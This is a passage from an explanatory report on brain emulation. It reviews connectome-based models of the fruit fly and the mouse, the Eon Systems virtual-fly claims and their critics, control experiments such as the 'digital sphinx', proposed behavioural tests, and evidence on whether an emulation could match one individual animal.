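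Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead used a learning algorithm to set them. Their model of the circuits that detect motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and every connection between the same two types has the same strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without a wiring map.

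The researchers fed the model video clips and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small second network could compute from the model's activity how things in the scene were moving. The second network received the model's activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers did not use recordings from real neurons to adjust the numbers, so they could save those recordings for testing.

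The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, experiments had already shown whether they respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction across the versions was right for all 32, and the best single version was right for 30. The model also correctly predicted which two families of neurons detect the direction of motion.

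Lappalainen and colleagues then gave the model less information to see which predictions would fail. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still distinguished cells that respond to brightening from cells that respond to dimming, but it predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. With only the connections between cell types, and no details for individual neurons, its predictions were poor. With the individual connections but no synapse counts, it predicted which cells respond to direction but not which direction they prefer.

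Giving all the excitatory neurons one set of properties and all the inhibitory neurons another made the model perform about as badly as it did with random numbers. Treating neurons as identical had been good enough for Shiu and colleagues' model of feeding reflexes, but detecting motion depends on some signals arriving later than others, which requires cells that differ. Testing a single behaviour therefore cannot settle which details an emulation needs.

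Lappalainen and colleagues assembled their wiring from pieces of two scans and repeated the pattern 721 times across the fly's eye. Their success is therefore evidence about the visual system of flies in general, but it doesn't show that a model can capture what is peculiar to one fly. Like Shiu and colleagues, they left out direct electrical links between neurons and the effects of neuromodulators.

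In real flies, one type of neuron responds to upward motion. All 50 versions had the same wiring, but this neuron responded to upward motion in one group of versions, responded to downward motion in a second, and had no preferred direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The versions with the direction backwards therefore performed less than half a percent worse than the correct ones, and someone who knew only the wiring and the scores would have had little reason to reject them.

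A single measurement could fix this. Once the researchers kept only the versions in which this type of neuron prefers upward motion, the two types that feed into it also behaved correctly.

### Why different settings can fit the same recordings

For example, suppose a neuron receives input from two others, A and B, and its output is the sum of the weights of its active inputs. In all the recordings, A and B fire together. One modeller gives A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, while another gives A 1 and B 3. Both models produce an output of 4 every time, which matches the recordings exactly. More recordings would not show which model is right if A and B always fired together. But if researchers silence A, the first model gives an output of 1 and the second gives 3, so they can check which matches the real neuron.

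Pooling data from several animals can make this worse. If half the flies had the first set of weights and half had the second, a modeller who averaged them would give A and B a weight of 2 each. The averaged model would also fit every recording, but with A silenced it would predict 2, which is wrong for every fly.

Real circuits do vary like this. The classic case, which Prinz, Bucher and Marder described in 2004, is a small group of neurons that produces a steady rhythm in a crab's digestive system. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* includes an example of two models of this circuit that fire in the same pattern despite having completely different ion channels and synapses. Very different parameter values can produce similar activity even in the model from *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which has only 31 parameters, whereas a detailed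 emulation would have billions.

Living circuits, like models, can work with different settings. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the properties that matter in the living circuit vary two- to sixfold, and argues that each animal has found its own "good enough" arrangement. Crabs with different arrangements all cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, and the differences become visible only under conditions extreme enough to make the rhythm collapse. A model with the wrong settings could therefore pass a wide range of ordinary tests, so a better test would deliberately disrupt the circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues want such experiments for fitting models too, because recordings without stimulation often can't determine the settings.

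*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used pairs of artificial networks to test how much a few recordings would help. The first network stood in for a brain. The second had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the first one's neurons, and the researchers trained it to match the activity of a sample of them. It could then predict the activity of the other neurons well above chance, which a network without the wiring could not do. The number of neurons the researchers had to record depended on how complex the network's overall activity was, and did not grow with the size of the network.

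This is encouraging for emulating large brains, in which most neurons will go unrecorded. But "well above chance" may be much less accurate than an emulation needs to be. The experiment was also easier than emulating a real brain, because the first network followed the same kind of equations as the second. If a brain uses neuropeptides and the model has none, no choice of settings will make them equivalent.

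Unknown settings can also make a wiring map look more important than it is. Researchers often show that wiring matters by shuffling it and checking that the model gets worse, as Shiu and colleagues did. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that this can be unfair. Modellers usually adjust the unknown settings until the real wiring works, and then use the same settings for the shuffled wiring, which might have done better with others. (Shiu and colleagues had only one number to adjust, so they had less room for this than most.)

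Liu repeated such comparisons in models of three fly circuits. In one version, Liu gave each wiring its own best settings. In another, Liu also ruled out settings that conflicted with available measurements from real flies. Some conclusions held in every comparison. For example, learning worked better when the dopamine signals for reward and punishment stayed separate, as they do in the real wiring.

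In a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, the real wiring leading out of the main cells did 9 percentage points better than a shuffled version when each had its own best settings, but 9 points worse when only realistic settings were allowed. The result depended on which kinds of cell respond to a smell, which the wiring map doesn't show. When Liu used the mixture of responding cells that brain imaging implies, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies learn smells with that wiring, so something else in the model must be wrong. The modellers might never have noticed this if they had been free to choose the mixture that worked best.

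### The mouse: a good sample of a small piece

No one has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain, so mouse models can't yet show whether such a map would be enough. The best available sample is MICrONS's cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have matched the wiring of almost 12,000 of its excitatory neurons with recordings of activity from the same cells, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*.

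An important question for the mouse is whether modellers can read a synapse's strength from its image. In the cortex, larger synapses are generally stronger, so measuring their size should give a better estimate of a connection's strength than counting them. To test how much such estimates could help, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, simulated scanning them, and tried to reconstruct each network's activity from the scan. They measured the match by correlation, where 1 is perfect.

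If the scan showed only which neurons connect, the correlation was 0.85 for networks with 10% of all possible connections and 0.38 for networks with 80%. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Rough estimates may be enough to rule out most wrong settings, at least when the modeller knows what task the network performs. It is still unknown how rough estimates from real tissue would be. Researchers also can't tell from a synapse's size alone whether a neuromodulator has temporarily made it more or less effective.

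A few researchers have started to use measured cortical wiring in artificial networks. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), the wiring influenced the network's behavior but did not determine it, and information about the neurons' activity was decisive. These networks are designed to perform tasks better by using features of the cortex, not to reproduce a particular mouse, so they are only weak evidence about emulation. Still, the result agrees with findings in flies.

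Earlier rodent models lacked measured wiring. The best known come from the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain. It produced useful software and data, and models of parts of the rat brain. One model had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the neurons in a rat by Schons's figures, and the modellers had to assume how those neurons connect.

Blue Brain never produced a whole rodent brain that behaved like a rodent. The project had no scan to work from, so this failure, which critics of brain emulation often cite, is little evidence about whether emulation from a scan would work. If one of its models behaved unlike a rat, the cause could have been the assumed wiring, the assumed properties of the neurons or something missing from the model. A smaller model from 2020, of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, has the same limitation. Its builders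 inferred how the neurons connect from several sets of data, then adjusted the model until it fired like a real mouse's cortex. As the crab circuit shows, such a match doesn't mean the settings are right.

### Which details could a scan leave out?

An emulation may need a detail that a scan doesn't have to record. If all neurons of one type have the same firing threshold, researchers can measure it once in other animals and look it up whenever they identify that type. Lappalainen and colleagues' model works largely like this. A scan has to record a detail only if it affects behaviour, differs between individuals and can't be inferred from the rest of the scan. Memories would be an example, depending on how brains store them.

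Researchers following the detail-first strategy would start with a highly detailed model and remove one detail at a time. After each removal, they should refit the remaining settings and check whether the model still predicts recordings it was not fitted to. Some of these recordings should be made while neurons are being switched on or off, because refitting can hide the loss of a detail when conditions stay the same. The researchers could then restore the detail using typical values for the species. If the model predicted the recordings as well with those values as with the individual's own, a scan would not need to capture that detail.

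In the table, gap junctions are channels that let electrical signals pass directly between neurons. Glia are brain cells other than neurons.

| Detail | Evidence so far | Experiment that would show whether it can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gap junctions | The scan behind the fly model doesn't show them, and the model predicts feeding and cleaning reflexes well without them. In worms they often join matching neurons on the left and right, which are eight times as likely as random pairs to affect each other. | Record worms with and without working gap junctions while stimulating each neuron. Check whether a model that has only chemical synapses can predict both sets of results. |
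| Receptors | Reversing the assumed effect of glutamate spoiled some of the fly model's predictions. The visual model needed correct signs to predict responses to brightening and dimming. | Map the receptors in several flies after recording their activity. Compare models that use each fly's own receptors with models that use typical ones for each cell type. |
| Neuropeptides | They carry fast signals in worms, and probably explain why the fly model missed Usnea. Their importance in larger brains is uncertain. | Fit models with and without neuropeptides to normal worms, then predict the responses of mutants that can't release them. Repeat in zebrafish, where the molecules have further to travel. |
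| Glia | The main worm, fly and mouse results come from models of neurons, so they hardly test whether glia matter. | Switch glia on and off in larval zebrafish while filming the neurons. Check whether a model without glia can predict what the neurons do next, including over minutes and hours. |
| Cell shape | Treating each neuron as a single point worked for fly reflexes. The visual model made an exception for one huge neuron, whose parts act almost independently. | Model that neuron both as a single point and in parts, and compare the predictions with new recordings from flies. Repeat with the larger, more branched neurons in a mapped piece of mouse cortex. |

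## Does lifelike behaviour show that a brain has been copied?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain to a simulated body and released a video in which the virtual fly follows a trail of taste towards some banana, stops to clean its dusty antennae, then walks on and eats. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The video drew millions of views within days, and many neuroscientists objected to the claim.

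### How Eon's fly works

Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Brain and body run in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae. The software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
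2. The software calculates how the rest of the brain model responds over 15 milliseconds.
3. It then reads a few output neurons that Eon's engineers picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. A motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

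The controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, produce most of the movement that a viewer sees. When oDN1 fires, the brain model in effect sends the command "go forward", and a controller computes the movements of all six legs. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord coordinate much of this movement, but the map Eon used covers only the brain.

A programmer could replace the whole brain model with four rules:

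- If the antennae are dusty, groom.
- If the mouthparts touch food, eat.
- If the taste is stronger on one side, turn that way.
- Otherwise, walk forward.

This script would send the same commands to the same controllers, so the video would look much the same. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one correct action at each moment, as Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out. EPFL, the Swiss university that developed NeuroMechFly, had described the body finding its way by sight and smell before Eon added its brain model.

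The video also shows a fly brain with neurons lighting up. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, that activity comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. Eon fed the visual model's output into the main brain model, but its engineers call the result "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

The brain model still has value. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted which taste cells suppress feeding, which a script could not have done because it has no neurons. But the evidence for that prediction came from experiments on living flies in 2024, and the video adds almost nothing to it. Even the feeding scene is a weak test, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned the model so that sugar would make MN9 fire.

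### What the "91%" measured

Andregg's post credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon's technical account doesn't explain the figure, and a reporter for The Verge could not work out what it meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026).

The figure is almost certainly the share of predictions in Shiu and colleagues' 2024 paper that agreed with experiments. Those predictions were mostly about neurons in feeding and grooming circuits, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether flies stop drinking when it is silenced. The model had no body at the time, so the figure does not depend on how Eon's virtual fly behaves.

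The announcement by Eon's co-founder, which Human Progress reposted, says the same brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the model's score in the test of 106 types of neuron, where the only behaviour was lifting the proboscis.

To justify a claim about behaviour, Eon would have to film real flies in a similar arena and compare their movements with the virtual fly's. Eon reports no such comparison in its technical account.

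### "Different levels" of upload

The technical account is much more cautious than the announcement. It warns that hunger, hormones, learning and other influences on a fly's behaviour are largely missing. The engineers set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. They say the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Andregg's post also had caveats, including that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories.

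When The Verge put the critics' objections to Andregg, he stood by the claim but said that uploading isn't "binary" and has "different levels". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted to see the behaviour compared with real data on clearly defined measures, and added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, arguing that the model lacks details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This criticism is slightly unfair because the model includes rough estimates of both.

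Carboncopies would ask whether the digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, changes its behaviour with its internal state, and carries an individual fly's memories. If not, Carboncopies considers it a generic model. Even Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the digital fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

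Andregg is right that copying a brain can succeed to different degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues' four scales are built on the same idea. But a company that claims a level has to say what its emulation can do and how well. On the four scales, Eon's fly would reach the first level for behaviour and score nothing for personality or learning. If using a measured wiring map were enough to count as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model, which had no body, would already have been one. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying fidelity, which could define its levels.

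### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk using the wiring of a worm. *The digital sphinx* (2026) shows that realistic walking can reveal little about a brain model.

The researchers modelled the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* without spikes, and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. The fly body had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its legs and body. They connected the sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.

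The researchers trained an artificial neural network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the 42 points that move the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many actions and gradually favours those that score higher. The decoder's score depended on how closely the leg movements matched recordings of real flies. The researchers never adjusted the connections between the worm's neurons.

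The fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole nervous system. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless" and say it isn't an emulation because its parts have lost their biological meaning.

Brunton and colleagues argue that all the learning happened in the decoder. As the legs swing, the sensors feed a repeating signal into the worm network, and its neurons respond with repeating signals. The decoder only has to learn how to combine these into leg movements. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they did not test one.

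The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with comments from three reviewers, who agreed with its warning but found gaps in the study. One asked for three controls: a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, and some other simple system in place of the worm. Without them, nobody can tell whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have been using a real rhythm-making circuit. Getting a worm's wiring to control less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight, might be much harder.

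Another reviewer asked how the researchers would have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way. If they had used a fly connectome and connected the senses correctly, the walking would have looked just as good. The paper describes no test that would have revealed a mistake inside the model.

The missing controls matter for explaining why the sphinx walks, but they don't affect the main result, which needs only one example of a wrong brain producing the right behaviour. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier example of realistic movement, produced without a brain map. An artificial network trained on the movements of real flies controls a simulated fly as it walks and flies.

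The sphinx was built differently from Eon's model. Eon says its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand and used separately trained controllers, whereas Brunton and colleagues trained a decoder on the worm's activity. But in both cases, the ability to walk came from training outside the connectome. The sphinx therefore shows that walking is no evidence that Eon's brain model is right, though it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

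### Does the right wiring help at all?

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included some of the controls that the sphinx lacked. It describes FlyGM, a trainable controller built from the whole fly connectome. Each neuron's state is a set of 32 numbers. At each step, every neuron adds up the inputs it receives through the real connections, and a small network shared by all the neurons updates each neuron's state.

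The researchers kept the connections fixed and trained almost everything else, including a set of properties for each neuron and the layers that link the brain to the senses and muscles. FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control the fly's body, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three other networks in the same way:

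- a rewired connectome, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had random partners
- a fully random network with the same number of neurons and connections
- an ordinary layered network with no wiring map and more adjustable numbers than FlyGM

The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
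|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM, connections only | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The full FlyGM also uses the number of synapses in each connection and whether they excite or inhibit, which the rewired and random networks did not have. The version in the second row leaves out this information, so comparing it with those networks is fairer. It still made smaller errors than the rewired connectome, but on sharp turns its advantage was about half the full model's. Jin and colleagues trained each network separately, which avoids the unfairness that Liu found in many wiring studies.

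The real wiring helps, but the rewired fly also walked. In a straight line its error was only two or three degrees larger, which someone watching a video would probably not notice. Shuffling the wiring did far more damage in Shiu and colleagues' model because nothing in that model could learn to compensate, whereas FlyGM has trained input and output layers and trained properties in between.

FlyGM also treats glutamate as a signal that excites neurons, an assumption that made Shiu and colleagues' model less accurate. It still walked better than the models it was compared with, so walking well is a poor test of whether the signs of connections are right. FlyGM's success is good evidence that a fly's wiring is a useful starting point for training a controller, but much weaker evidence that the controller's neurons do what the same neurons do in a fly.

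### Doom, Minecraft and Mario

The release of the male fly connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted many similar demonstrations. Gizmodo (2026) describes several, including one in which the simulated neurons control a fly's movement in Minecraft and another in which Mario repeatedly bumps into walls. In the Doom version, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and software converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the model will learn to avoid damage. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that it was not yet known whether the model could learn enough to navigate the game.

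Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. Some used a flexible network trained on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point". Later attempts could be more informative because the new map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to move a virtual body through the fly's own motor circuits instead of ready-made controllers.

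### What a good test would include

A repertoire test would check whether an emulation shows the full range of its species' behaviour, in the right circumstances and for the right reasons. Because a good body model can make a poor brain model look lifelike, the testers should choose one body and use it for every brain model. They should also bar builders from training a decoder on the tested behaviours. Ideally, the brain model would control the body through the fly's own nerve cord and motor neurons. This isn't fully possible yet because, as Brunton and colleagues point out, researchers have only partly matched the thousands of sensory and motor neurons in the fly maps to the body's sensors and muscles.

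To build a catalogue of natural behaviour, testers would film many real flies and record what they do, for how long, and what they do next. Michigan Medicine's *Fruit flies feast for pleasure as well as necessity* gives a good example for feeding. Researchers recorded 50 flies and more than 1,500 feeding events, sorted the events into four categories, and found that hungry flies fed more often and for longer. A full catalogue would also cover walking, grooming, courtship, fighting, flight and rest, in both hungry and well-fed flies. Eon's fly would fail the hunger comparison because its brain model does not include hunger.

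Testers could then compare how often each behaviour occurs. If $p_i$ is the share of occasions on which real flies choose behaviour $i$, and $q_i$ is the emulation's share, a simple measure of the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for no overlap. Suppose that after grooming, real flies walk 50% of the time, stand still 30% and groom again 20%, while an emulation walks 90% of the time and stands still 10%. Then $D$ is 0.4. A script that always walks after grooming would score 0.5, so the emulation is barely better than the script. Testers should also compare two groups of real flies with each other. If these differ by 0.05, nobody should expect an emulation to do better than that.

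Testers should include new situations in which a fly has several reasonable options. They might put dust on its antennae just as it tastes sugar, mix the sugar with something bitter, or make a shadow loom while it eats. They would record what real flies do first and withhold the results from the builders. The script above would always groom before eating because its author happened to put that rule first.

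**Activity inside the brain.** Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Testers could turn the virtual fly and check whether the same thing happens. The Carboncopies Foundation wants a closer match, with the model's neurons firing in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. That is reasonable for average patterns, but requiring every spike to match would be too strict, because even the same fly's brain doesn't respond identically twice.

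One test is to switch off the same neurons in the emulation and in living flies, then compare the effects. Shiu and colleagues did this on a small scale with flies' response to water. Their model predicted that flies need six particular neurons to extend the proboscis normally, and was right about five. It predicted that silencing five others would make little difference, and was right about four. Tests like this are hard to pass with a bad brain model because the model has to get the causes of the behaviour right as well as the behaviour.

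The choice of stimulus matters too. In the model, silencing a neuron usually had the largest effect when the taste signal was weak, because other neurons could make up for the loss when the signal was strong. Tests that used only very sweet food could miss most of the differences between a good model and a bad one.

Testers could give flies a drug that blocks one type of receptor, block the same receptor in the emulation, and see whether both change their behaviour in the same way. A drug affects neurons all over the brain at once, so this would test parts of the emulation that silencing a few neurons doesn't. Testers couldn't do this with Shiu and colleagues' model, because it doesn't include individual receptors.

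Every part of the test should also include deliberately wrong models, tuned for as long and with as much data as the emulation. In 2019, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* already compared a network of 20,089 fly neurons with a shuffled version.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well as the emulation |
|---|---|
| Fly wiring with scrambled partners | The test doesn't depend on which neurons connect to which. |
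| Worm wiring | The body or the trained layers are producing the behaviour. |
| A short script | The situations are too simple or too predictable. |
| An ordinary network trained on films of flies | Imitating flies is enough to pass. |

The script and the ordinary network can take only the behavioural parts of the test, because neither has fly neurons to silence. Those parts should therefore not decide the result alone.

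Testers should report each part separately, because an average can hide a complete failure at courtship behind hundreds of easy successes at walking, much as the 106 proboscis tests raised the "91%". To pass, an emulation should beat every control by a clear margin on each part, and should differ from real flies by little more than two groups of real flies differ from each other.

A pass would be good evidence that the emulation reproduces how flies of that species behave, and that it does so partly through the same neurons. It would be weaker evidence about circuits that the silencing tests and drugs did not reach, and no evidence about whether the emulation feels anything. It also couldn't show that the emulation matches the particular fly it was copied from, because the test compares it only with flies in general, and an emulation that had lost everything distinctive about its original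 could still pass.

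## Can an emulation be matched to the one animal it was copied from?

Suppose researchers film a fly before scanning its brain and find that it turns left at 70% of junctions. A model built from typical values for the species would turn left about half the time, which is normal for a fly but doesn't match this fly's behavior. To be an individual emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, the model would have to resemble this fly more than it resembles any other.

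Researchers don't yet have a complete brain map and a long behavioural record from the same fly, so they can't test whether an emulation matches the individual it was copied from. But experiments on living animals show which behavioural quirks last long enough to test and, in a few cases, which brain differences are associated with them.

### Quirks that last

The most useful experiments compare animals with nearly identical genes that grew up in the same conditions. Someone who knew only the strain and the conditions couldn't predict how these animals would differ. If emulations of the animals reproduce these differences, and the builders never saw how the originals behaved, the information must have come from the scans.

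Turning bias is the best-studied quirk. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, tracked hundreds of flies at a time as they explored. Some strongly preferred left turns and others right, even within inbred strains. Each fly kept its bias for life, but two left-biased parents did not have left-biased offspring. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022) reports a much larger dataset on flies walking in Y-shaped mazes, where they choose left or right each time they cross the centre. On average the flies turned right 49.6% of the time. The standard deviation between individuals was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the strain, so a fly that turns left 70% of the time is unusual but not extreme.

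Flies also differ in how they walk towards things they see. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) linked this to a group of visual neurons called the dorsal cluster neurons. The researchers put each fly on a platform between two black stripes that it couldn't reach, and the fly walked back and forth between them. Some flies kept to a narrow path and others wandered. The researchers tested the same flies on three separate days, and the correlations between scores from different days were 0.74 to 0.77.

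The researchers then examined the neurons of 103 flies. The more the wiring differed between the left and right sides of the brain, the narrower the fly's path, with a correlation of 0.67. The true correlation may be a little lower, because this was one of the strongest links in a search through 36 measures of behaviour and 37 of anatomy. But when the researchers silenced the neurons in other flies, the correlation disappeared, so the wiring difference probably helps cause the difference in paths.

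Preferences for smells are much less stable. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, gave flies three minutes to choose between two unpleasant smells, then filmed activity in the part of each fly's brain that first processes smells. One pattern of activity explained 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies. A fly's first choice explained only 12% of the variation in its choice three hours later. The neural activity was the better predictor because a single three-minute choice is a very noisy measurement, and comparing two choices includes the noise from both.

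A newer finding could make an especially good test. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), flies walked in a virtual world whose one landmark served as a sun. Many picked a direction and kept to it for tens to hundreds of metres, correcting their course when the experimenters rotated the scene. They resumed the same direction after 12 hours in darkness. If flies chose all directions equally often, an emulation heading in a random direction would come within 18 degrees of its original's direction only a tenth of the time. But the chosen direction may be closer to a memory than to a fixed trait, so the features of the scan that reveal one may not reveal the other.

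Mice differ in more complicated ways, and the differences grow over time. In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), Freund and colleagues kept 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure for three months, which Scientific American put at 10 to 15% of a mouse's life. The mice became less alike in how widely they roamed, and those that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming accounted for 20% of the variation in new neurons.

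Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023), in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, found the same 20% in 38 female mice that lived in 70 linked cages for 12 weeks. Some kept exploring throughout, while others gradually settled down. Neither experiment shows whether roaming leads to new neurons or new neurons lead to roaming. More important for testers, a mouse's individuality comes partly from its experiences, so an emulation has to match the mouse as it was shortly before the scan.

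Roaming is only one trait, and *Individual differences in mice* (Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry, 2019) describes a broader method developed by Forkosh, Karamihalev and colleagues. They dyed the fur of each mouse in a group a different colour, filmed the group and scored 60 behaviours, such as chasing, fleeing and time spent in the nest. They then used an algorithm to search for combinations of behaviours that differed between mice but stayed constant in each mouse, and found four. When the researchers mixed up the groups, which is stressful for mice, some behaviours changed but the four traits remained stable. These traits would be better targets for an emulation than any single behaviour, because they depend less on which other mice are present.

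Living conditions before the scan affect how easy animals are to tell apart. According to *Adult hippocampal neurogenesis shapes ideomotor action control in mice*, mice in a stimulating environment differ more from one another than mice in standard cages. Churgin and colleagues make a similar point about flies. Testers should therefore raise the animals they plan to scan in varied surroundings, since a mouse from a bare cage would have less individuality for an emulation to reproduce.

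The evidence for simpler animals is thinner. Genetically identical worms differ consistently in how they forage, and the differences depend on serotonin, a neuromodulator. *Environmental and Molecular Modulation of Motor Individuality in Larval Zebrafish* describes handedness-like biases in fish, including clones. But some apparent individual differences disappear when researchers repeat the test. One common test records which way a fish swims around a barrier. When researchers tested the same fish repeatedly, in five species, consistent differences between individuals accounted for less than 8% of the variation, which leaves little consistent preference for an emulation to match.

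### How much brains differ, and whether a scan would show it

Wiring varies between individual flies, as it does between worms. In Linneweber and colleagues' flies, the number of dorsal cluster neurons ranged from 22 to 68. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of neurons that connects to only one side of the brain in about 95% of flies. It connects to both sides in the rest, so a model that assumed the usual arrangement would be wrong for those flies.

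Most of these differences may not matter, but the table lists some that predict behaviour. The fly examples come from Linneweber and colleagues, Churgin and colleagues, and earlier experiments that Churgin and colleagues review.

| Quirk | Related difference in the brain | Would an electron microscope show it? |
|---|---|---|
| How straight a fly walks between two stripes | Left-right asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons | Yes |
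| Whether a fly tends to turn left or right | Left-right difference in how densely certain neurons form synapses | Probably |
| How often a male fly sings during courtship | Number of synapses between two types of neuron | Yes |
| How long a fly waits before taking off unprompted | Extra branches on certain neurons | Yes |
| Which of two smells a fly prefers | Density of a protein found at synapses | Partly, by counting the synapses |
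| How a worm forages | Serotonin signalling | Mostly not |

Ordinary scans should record most of the differences in the table, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to emulate a particular fly. But researchers have mainly looked at features they could already label and photograph, so the table would consist mostly of wiring differences even if half of a fly's quirks came from receptors or neuropeptides.

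The links are also far from complete. In Churgin and colleagues' experiment, the density of the synaptic protein explained 22% of the variation in preference among the first 22 flies, but only 8% in a second group of 31, a result that could have been due to chance. They also built a 3,062-neuron model of the smell-processing region. Varying the density of its synapses, or which sensory neurons it included, produced differences between simulated flies similar to those between real flies. This makes synapses a plausible source of the differences in preference, but the researchers did not model the individual flies they had tested.

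Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop disagreed about how much detail would be needed to emulate a particular individual. John Fiala thought modellers would need at least spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses. Others thought modellers would also need ion channels and the currents inside each neuron. Later evidence hasn't settled the matter, but it suggests that filling gaps in a scan with typical values is risky. Doing so may be harmless in a model of flies in general, but it makes an emulation of one fly more like the average fly if the missing details are what made that fly unusual.

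### The noise ceiling

An animal doesn't behave exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect emulation wouldn't fully match its original's record. The best score it could get is called the noise ceiling. To estimate this ceiling, testers first need to know each measurement's reliability, which they can find by testing the same group of animals twice and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. They can do the same for the emulations.

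Each score is partly a stable trait and partly noise. If the reliability is $r$, the correlation between a score and the trait behind it is $\sqrt{r}$. For originals with reliability $r_O$ and emulations with reliability $r_E$, the highest correlation that testers should expect between the two is therefore

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_O \times r_E}$$

For example, if the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.54}$, or about 0.73, so a correlation of 0.70 would be nearly as good as possible.

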